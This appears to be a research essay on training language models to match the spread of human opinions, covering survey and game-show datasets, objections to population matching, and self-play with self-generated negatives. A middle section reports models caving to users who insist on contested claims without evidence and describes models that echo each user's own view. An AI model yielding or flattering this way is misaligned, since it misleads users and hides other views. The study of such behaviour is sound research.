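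The first dataset contained 1,506 questions the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. On one question, 54 percent called more spending on education a top priority, 34 percent an important but lesser one, and 8 percent a lower priority, while 4 percent opposed it. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move between the options, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On questions the model hadn't seen, the mean distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after.

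More than half of this gain came from less extreme probabilities. Without any training, applying one temperature to all of the original model's answers reduced the distance to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. Jo's conclusion that training beats temperature scaling is true only of the single temperature. The per-question comparison is somewhat unfair to training, though, because choosing each temperature requires knowing the survey result in advance.

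Training on one topic usually improved the match with human answers on others. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID helped with questions about trust in institutions. But the model's written answers to eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, did not noticeably change. It had learned how often to choose each answer letter, which may do little for someone who asks for an argument. Its accuracy on general knowledge also fell in almost all of 15 randomly chosen subjects.

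The second dataset came from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 newspapers). This time the model had to write the answers itself. Jo measured the match with total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. On new questions, the distance fell by about 0.07 to 0.67, which is still a poor match. The share of questions for which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30 to 20 percent.

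This model lost much of its creative ability. It ended about a third of its stories too early and consistently stopped its jokes before the punchline. One likely reason is that all its training targets were a few words long, so it learned to stop early. However, the jokes it started were more varied than those of the original model, which told mostly one kind.

### Objections to matching a population

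People can be wrong or prejudiced, and a model that matches their answers will be too. If 20 percent of a population believes a false medical claim, a perfectly matched model would assert it in one answer out of five. Xiao and colleagues reply that matching is only for questions without a single correct answer. That rule works for arithmetic, but many disputes mix facts with values. Someone who opposes car-free streets may cite a false statistic about lost trade, and training on such answers would teach the model both the position and the statistic. Removing extreme reward functions, as Halpern and colleagues propose, doesn't help against a prejudice that most people share.

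Someone also has to choose which population's answers the model should match. Jo's targets represent Americans, so a perfect match would still misrepresent everyone else. Methods without group labels leave this choice to whoever recruited the raters. If a community makes up 3 percent of raters but 20 percent of users, developers can't give its ratings more weight unless they know which ratings came from it. Spectrum Tuning handles this better because the description in the prompt can name a country or a person, although the model has to know enough about them to answer accurately.

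Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, find a similar problem in evaluation. Researchers who judge whether a model gave good reasons will tend to apply their own community's standards and may mark down appeals to lived experience or Indigenous knowledge. Among other remedies, they suggest using judges whose standards reflect those of the model's users. Developers could choose target answers by the same rule, but it would not settle whose standards to use, for the most part, when a service has users in every country.

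Their main objection is that a model can match a population perfectly while repeating each user's own view back to them. Suppose 60 percent of users favour A and 40 percent favour D, and the model gives each user the answer they favour. Its answers split 60 to 40, like the population's, but no user sees another view. A test that leaves out the user's opinion can't detect this, because the model changes its answer only when that opinion is included.

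One experiment tested how readily models give in, using short conversations in which a user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of 100. Annotators judged that new arguments or evidence had driven only 18 and 11 percent of these revisions, respectively, but those figures were bound to be low because the user never gave a reason to change position. The experiment shows that both models often gave in, but it didn't measure whether either model's answers matched the spread of answers in a human population, so it can't show whether the two occur together.

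One reply is to test models with users who state different opinions, as well as measuring the overall match. Halpern and colleagues argue that using a small set of models also limits echo chambers, because the set can't be tailored to every individual. But on a question that splits people 60 to 40, two models are enough to create an echo chamber if each user gets the model that agrees with them.

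### Adding self-generated negatives

Preference matching already contains a penalty on typical answers. Its entropy term changes the reward for an answer from r to r − log p, where p is the probability that the model gives that answer, so the more common of two equally good answers gets a lower reward. Suppose raters prefer A to D by 60 to 40, but the model gives A 90 percent of the time. With D's reward set to 0 and A's to 0.41, the adjusted rewards are 0.51 for A and 2.30 for D, and the average over the model's answers is 0.69. Because A is below the average, reinforcement learning treats it as a negative example and makes it less likely. When the model's split reaches 60 to 40, both adjusted rewards are 0.92 and the probabilities stop changing. MARA and inverse probability scaling also penalize common answers, but they are designed to make good answers equally likely.

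Xiao and colleagues in effect tried this combination. They trained with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the current model and makes those that score below expectation less likely. They didn't run a version without these negative examples, so we can't tell from their results what the examples contributed.

SPL could use self-generated negatives without any change to its loss, since raters could compare two of the model's own answers. Slocum and colleagues used existing preference datasets instead. The loss would also fit self-play fine-tuning, and the one-round calculation then gives

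$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,p_t(y\mid x)^{\beta-1}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, answers A, B, C and D had shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent in the dataset and 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent in the model. Ordinary self-play, with α and β both at 0.1, reduced D to 1 percent. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the ideal result is about 21, 28, 32 and 20 percent, which gives D four times its share of the dataset. The model matches the dataset's shares only when both are 1. Weakening the reference model's influence would therefore stop self-play from shrinking D's share in this example, but it could make a rare answer far too common.

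Spectrum Tuning and Jo's method train only on target answers. Their datasets would suit self-play well because they contain many people's answers in known proportions, unlike the chatbot-written targets in the original self-play experiments. Neither paper reports using self-play. The method in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* is closer to self-play because it samples the model's own answers and penalizes stances that exceed a target share.

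Reward ensembles and population-proportional alignment could also use comparisons between the model's own answers. In an ensemble, one model could learn to give an answer that another learns to avoid, so training against an answer need not remove it from the service as a whole. But an ensemble can learn to prefer an answer only from comparisons that include it or something like it, and a model that has nearly stopped giving that answer will rarely supply them.
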